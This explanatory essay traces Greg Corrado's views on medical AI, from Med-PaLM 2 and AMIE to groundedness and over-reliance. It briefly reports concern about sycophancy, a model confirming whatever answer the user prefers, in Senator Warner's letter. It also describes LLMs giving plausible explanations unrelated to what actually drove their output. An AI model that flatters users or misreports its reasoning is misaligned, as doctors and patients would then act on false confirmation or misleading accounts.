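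Every doctor in that trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But the researchers inserted the errors in this trial themselves, and a better model would not necessarily make doctors quicker to notice the mistakes that remain. Medical experience may protect them more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, more advanced training greatly reduced over-reliance, though the sample was very small.

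Doctors can also trust a tool too little. Medical Economics describes algorithm aversion, a tendency to override automated advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and says it is strongest among highly trained experts. How quickly doctors come to trust a tool is only part of the problem. They also need a way to tell which of its answers to trust, and a few good weeks of using it may not give them one.

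### Off-label AI

Corrado was most surprised that doctors used AI for things its makers had never intended. He compared this to prescribing a drug "off label", for instance to patients in an age group that the clinical trials left out, or for a slightly different condition. Doctors do this routinely and it is legal. He had expected them to use an AI system only for its stated purpose, which he later considered naive.

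He saw two ways to respond. Developers can accept that doctors will experiment and help them find out how the tool behaves in new situations, or they can build guardrails that check how people are using the system and detect unintended uses. He did not choose between them. Google's own experience gives some reason to support experiments. The company's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* says that the best uses of a medical AI system sometimes differ from the ones its developers first had in mind.

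The comparison with drugs makes off-label AI sound safer than it is. A doctor who prescribes off label can often draw on published studies and watch how the patient responds. An image classifier may give an answer for a patient unlike any in its training data, with no sign that something is wrong. And if bias can be judged only for a stated use, as Corrado argues, nobody has judged it for an off-label use. Supporting doctors would therefore have to include measuring how well the system works on the new patients, which is much more work than giving advice.

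Guardrails can also have drawbacks. In the Thai clinics, the filter that rejected poor photographs prevented unreliable results, but it also sent some people on journeys they did not need. The revised procedure kept the filter and added a specialist's review, which is a sensible compromise where there are enough specialists.

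## What changed in his message after large language models arrived?

Most of what was new in Corrado's message in 2023 follows from the difference between grading photographs, as Google's retinal system does, and writing answers to medical questions, as Med-PaLM 2 does. He helped to announce Med-PaLM 2 in March of that year.

### Med-PaLM 2

In *Our latest health AI research updates*, Matias and Corrado (2023) wrote that Google had spent several years taking a "move slow and test things" approach to health AI. They called Med-PaLM 2 "expert-level" because it had scored 85% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. But they also reported "significant gaps" in its answers and said that making it work in real settings would take a lot more effort.

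Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), including Corrado, published the details two months later in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. Their main test had 1,273 multiple-choice questions. The first Med-PaLM had answered 67.2% of them correctly, and the best version of Med-PaLM 2 answered 86.5%.

Part of the gain came from building on a newer general model, and part from extra training on medical questions. The team also used ensemble refinement, in which the model first writes 11 explanations, each ending in an answer. It then receives the question and all 11 explanations, and writes a revised explanation and answer 33 times. The most common of the 33 answers becomes the final answer.

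In March 2023, Matias and Corrado wrote that Med-PaLM 2 "far surpasses similar AI models". That was out of date within a month. *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, lists a score of 86.1%, published on 12 April 2023, for GPT-4-base, an unreleased version of OpenAI's general-purpose model. The gap between the two models' scores amounts to about five questions on the test.

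Patients' questions rarely come with multiple-choice answers, so the researchers also had physicians compare long answers to 1,066 questions of the kind the public asks. The physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria. For example, they thought its answer better reflected medical consensus 72.9% of the time. It did worse on the ninth criterion because its answers contained more inaccurate or irrelevant information. Length may explain some of both results, since a longer answer can cover more but also has more room for mistakes. On a smaller set of questions, Med-PaLM 2's median answer was 794 characters long and the physicians' was about 338.

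The journal version adds a pilot study using questions that doctors had sent to a consultation service while treating patients. Specialists preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers over general physicians' 65% of the time, but they preferred other specialists' answers over the model's about 60% of the time.

### "My family's healthcare journey"

Corrado was blunter with the Wall Street Journal that July, when hospitals including the Mayo Clinic had been testing Med-PaLM 2 for about three months. Shin (2023), in *Google wants its A.I. to transform health care next*, quotes him as saying he didn't feel the technology was "yet at a place where I would want it" in his family's healthcare. But he also said it expands the useful roles for AI in medicine "by 10-fold", according to Inquirer Technology's *Google medical chatbot under hospital testing*.

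These remarks are compatible, since a technology can have many future uses and still be unready for most of them. Corrado did not say what he was counting, so nobody can check the number.

The tension with Google's plans is more awkward. According to The Decoder's *Google is field-testing its generative medical language model in a clinical setting*, the company thought the model could be particularly useful in countries with limited access to doctors. An imperfect tool may well be better than no doctor, and Corrado's family never faced that choice. But patients in those countries would also find it hardest to get a second opinion when the tool was wrong.

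A month later, Mark Warner (2023), a US senator from Virginia, quoted part of the statement in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Warner wrote that he feared hospitals were adopting unproven technology too early. He included the remark about family care, attributing it only to "a senior research director at Google", but left out the one about a tenfold expansion. He then cited the physicians' finding about inaccurate or irrelevant content.

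Warner quoted Corrado accurately, and the half he left out does not weaken the quotation. He was more selective about the research, mentioning the one criterion on which physicians' answers had won but none of the eight on which they had lost. He asked twelve good questions, including whether Google had tested the model for sycophancy, a tendency to confirm whatever answer the user seems to prefer, and whether patients would know about its use in their care and could refuse it. He also asked what documentation and test results the hospitals had received. Six days earlier, on the GV podcast, Corrado had called that kind of transparency "critical".

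### From recognising patterns to producing them

In that podcast, Corrado said that AI had suddenly acquired "the gift of gab" and explained why LLMs need safeguards that earlier systems did not. The earlier systems recognised patterns by picking from a short list. The retinal software, for example, chooses one of five grades, and a specialist can count its errors. LLMs produce patterns and can write anything, including statements about events that never happened.

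An LLM builds a text one word (or piece of a word) at a time. The probability it gives to a whole text of n words is

P(w₁, …, wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next word, given the prompt and the words so far. The calculation's only information about the patient comes from the prompt, and no term compares the finished text with what happened in the consulting room. Suppose a doctor forgets to ask about allergies. The model may still write "no known allergies" because the phrase is common in medical notes. Another doctor might then rely on that note and prescribe penicillin. This is a failure of groundedness, which Corrado said had become more important as Google turned to generative AI.

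He had seen a harmless version of the same fault eight years earlier, in Smart Reply's tendency to suggest "I love you". When Bálint Miklós of the Gmail team first proposed automatic replies, Corrado told him the idea sounded too much like passing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. They tried it anyway, and he described the result in Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) as a pair of neural networks. One converts the email into a vector, and the other generates a reply from that vector word by word.

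The system suggested "I love you" so often because the phrase is common in email. The engineers fixed this by adjusting each reply's score for how common the reply is in general. In its simplest form, the new score would be

P(reply | email) / P(reply)

Suppose "I love you" has a 2% chance of following a certain email about lunch and a 2% chance of following any email. Its score is 1. "Noon works for me" has only a 1% chance of following this email, but a 0.01% chance of following any email, so it scores 100 and ranks higher. The correction favours replies that fit the particular message, but it doesn't account for whether noon works for the person replying.

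That hardly mattered with Smart Reply, because the user read a few words and chose whether to tap on them. The product was a success. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016), a paper Corrado co-wrote, reports that the product assisted with 10% of all mobile replies in Google's Inbox app. That October, Corrado told Google's China blog that it could manage only short, informal replies and couldn't yet handle more complex ones.

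By 2023 the systems could draft a whole medical note, and the user could no longer check the output at a glance. Corrado told GV that he didn't think anyone could yet use these tools to draft a note and "imagine that everything that's in there is actually going to be factual". His doubt is reasonable because even a small error rate adds up over a whole note. If a note contains 30 statements and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole note is right 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% of the time. To get 99% of notes entirely right, the system could make only about one error in every 3,000 statements.

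Four weeks later he was helping to promote such a product. *How 3 healthcare organizations are using generative AI* (Gupta and Corrado, 2023) described a pilot at the US hospital company HCA Healthcare in which an app turned doctors' conversations with patients into draft notes. Physicians reviewed and finalised each draft before it entered the patient's record, and HCA planned to extend the system to more hospitals that year. This fits his warning only if the reviewers catch the errors. The over-reliance experiments described earlier, in which even experienced radiologists accepted wrong suggestions, are a reason to measure how often they do.

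### Can a system explain itself in conversation?

Corrado's answer to ungrounded text was to ask the system, "why did you say that? Show me the references". Alex Wiltschko, one of the GV hosts, asked whether engineers should build this into the model or add it as a separate system. Corrado saw advantages in a separate "auditor" that analyses the output afterwards, and said it gave people a certain sense of security. But he expected conversation to become the dominant approach, because people naturally ask follow-up questions and a conversational system can attempt kinds of explanation its designers never planned for. The user then decides whether the answer is satisfying.

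An LLM writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, by producing likely text, so the explanation may not give the real reason for the answer. For example, a system might flag a chest X-ray because of a label that one hospital, with unusually sick patients, prints on its films. When the radiologist asks for the reason, the system may describe a faint shadow in the lower lung, because radiology reports often mention faint shadows. That explanation would sound right but have nothing to do with what triggered the warning. A related problem is that Med-PaLM 2's exam method chooses the final answer by a vote among 33 attempts, so no single attempt's explanation can fully account for it.

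How much this matters depends on what the doctor needs to know. For a drafted note, the doctor needs to know whether each sentence is true. The doctor or a separate auditor can check that against a recording of the consultation without knowing why the model wrote it. The journal version of the Med-PaLM 2 paper describes a step in this direction called chain of retrieval, in which the model searches for relevant sources and ties its claims to them. For the X-ray, the reason matters more, because a system that relies on the hospital's label will fail at other hospitals. Conversation with the model is least reliable in this case, and only tests on other hospitals' images would expose the fault.

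User satisfaction is also a weak test. In the Pakistani trial, doctors trained in AI could reject GPT-4o's advice, but errors planted in it still misled them. Corrado's preference for a separate auditor "at the current moment" therefore looks wiser than his enthusiasm for its replacement.

### Overselling, and who controls the brakes

GV's last question was what people should worry about over the next ten years. Without naming anyone, Corrado warned about those who "oversell or aggrandize the capabilities of these technologies before they're ready", which he said happens repeatedly after technical breakthroughs. He recommended "open, methodical scientific measurement" and letting more people shape and regulate the technology. He wanted "the right kind of speedometer and braking system", so that society could absorb changes at a comfortable pace.

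This warning partly applies to Google's own announcements. One post called a model "expert-level", a generous description for a model that did well on multiple-choice questions but had significant gaps elsewhere, as the post admitted. In the same answer to GV, Corrado predicted that affordable and equitable care would need AI, and that truly personalised medicine would be possible only with it. He mentioned no measurements to support either prediction.

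He also left open who would do the measuring. One critic told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that, because independent testing wasn't required, the public had "to rely on the company's words" that it had evaluated its systems properly. She wanted separate evaluations at each hospital that customised the software. That is a sensible addition to Corrado's remedy, which depends on the measurements being made independently.

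### His statements in 2024

*Three Epochs of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Howell, Corrado and DeSalvo, January 2024) shows most clearly how his thinking had changed. It divides the history of AI into three periods. In the first, people wrote rules or built probabilistic models. In the second, deep learning systems learned from labelled examples, and each did one task. In the third, a single model performs many tasks without retraining, and a short instruction can change what it does. Asking for a note "for a specialist consultant" and then "for the patient's mother" produces very different texts. The paper calls this "a major revolution" that also brings new risks, such as hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

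That revises Corrado's 2016 statement to the China blog that each of Google Assistant's services needed its own model and specialists. It also makes his advice on bias harder to follow. He wanted developers to test a system for each intended use, but a model that takes instructions in plain language has far more possible uses than anyone can test.

He also discussed the benefits and risks of generative AI with John Halamka, the president of Mayo Clinic Platform, in a conversation that Google's *HLTH 2023* (2023) announced. At The Check Up in 2024 he presented AMIE, an experimental LLM system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Patient actors had rated its conversations well, but Fierce Healthcare's *Google's healthcare AI ambitions* (2024) reports that he reminded the audience these were simulations, not "necessarily representative of everyday clinical practice". Google still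 needed to find out whether AMIE was useful in a real clinic. In the same talk he announced "a new era of AI innovation at Google" and said it was time to use real workflows to evaluate AI that drafts radiology reports.

### What happened when AMIE met real patients

Google ran the study he had asked for, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, one of the partners in his 2024 talk. Corrado is not among the authors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) recruited 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit. A physician watched every chat live, with instructions to stop it if, for example, the patient was in danger or seriously distressed. After the chat, the physician corrected any mistakes with the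 patient. The patient's own doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

The supervisors never had to stop a chat. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the medical records and found the final diagnosis on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three suggestions in 75%. Independent clinicians, who did not know which plans came from AMIE, found no significant difference between its plans and the doctors' in safety or appropriateness. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

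*The Lancet* published the study of 98 patients in October 2026. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the supervisors corrected or added to as many as six of the chats. It is encouraging that none of the 98 chats was stopped, but a larger service could still have many that need stopping. If 3% of chats needed stopping, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no stops in 98 chats, and a service with 10,000 chats a year would need 300 stops. The study also excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone without a computer. The 90% may be a little inflated, since the doctors had seen AMIE's suggestions before they made their own diagnoses.

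Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), has a headline that goes further than the study's design allows. The study covered one hospital and had no comparison group, so it cannot establish an effect on patient-physician relationships. A randomised comparison is the obvious next step, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes one under way across the United States with the healthcare company Included Health.

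The study supports Corrado's claim that LLMs would widen the uses of medical AI. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, with no extra medical training. Two years earlier, Google had trained Med-PaLM 2 specifically to answer medical questions. But supervising every chat takes a lot of work, and it shows that the developers were still far from letting the system work alone.

His caution about drafted text has held up too. Diaz (2026), in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reports on an October 2026 *Nature* study in which a Google health agent beat the company's Gemini model on personal health tasks, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps and so needed careful reading. A safety gap need not be an invented fact, so the figure does not directly measure groundedness.

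Researchers have made less progress on the open measurement he wanted. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review from June 2026, still describes hallucination as a critical concern that limits the use of LLMs in healthcare. Of the 21 sources in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review from November 2026, only five tested models or reported other empirical work. The rest were reviews, conceptual papers and opinion. Five studies provide little evidence for deciding when a drafted note is safe to sign, though other reviews with different search terms might find more experiments.

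### Before and after

LLMs changed the kind of mistake Corrado warned about. In 2016 he talked about engineers who gave a system the wrong task, and in 2023 about fluent but inaccurate text. He gave up the idea that every service needs its own model. In 2018 he had pointed to researchers' tools for looking inside a system, but he later came to expect that doctors would question a system by talking to it.

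He still described AI as a tool that helps people care for each other and left the final decision to the doctor. He was also as optimistic as before. In both his 2017 forecast about doctors' "healing powers" and his 2023 claim of a tenfold expansion, he promised a very large benefit without saying how anyone would measure it.
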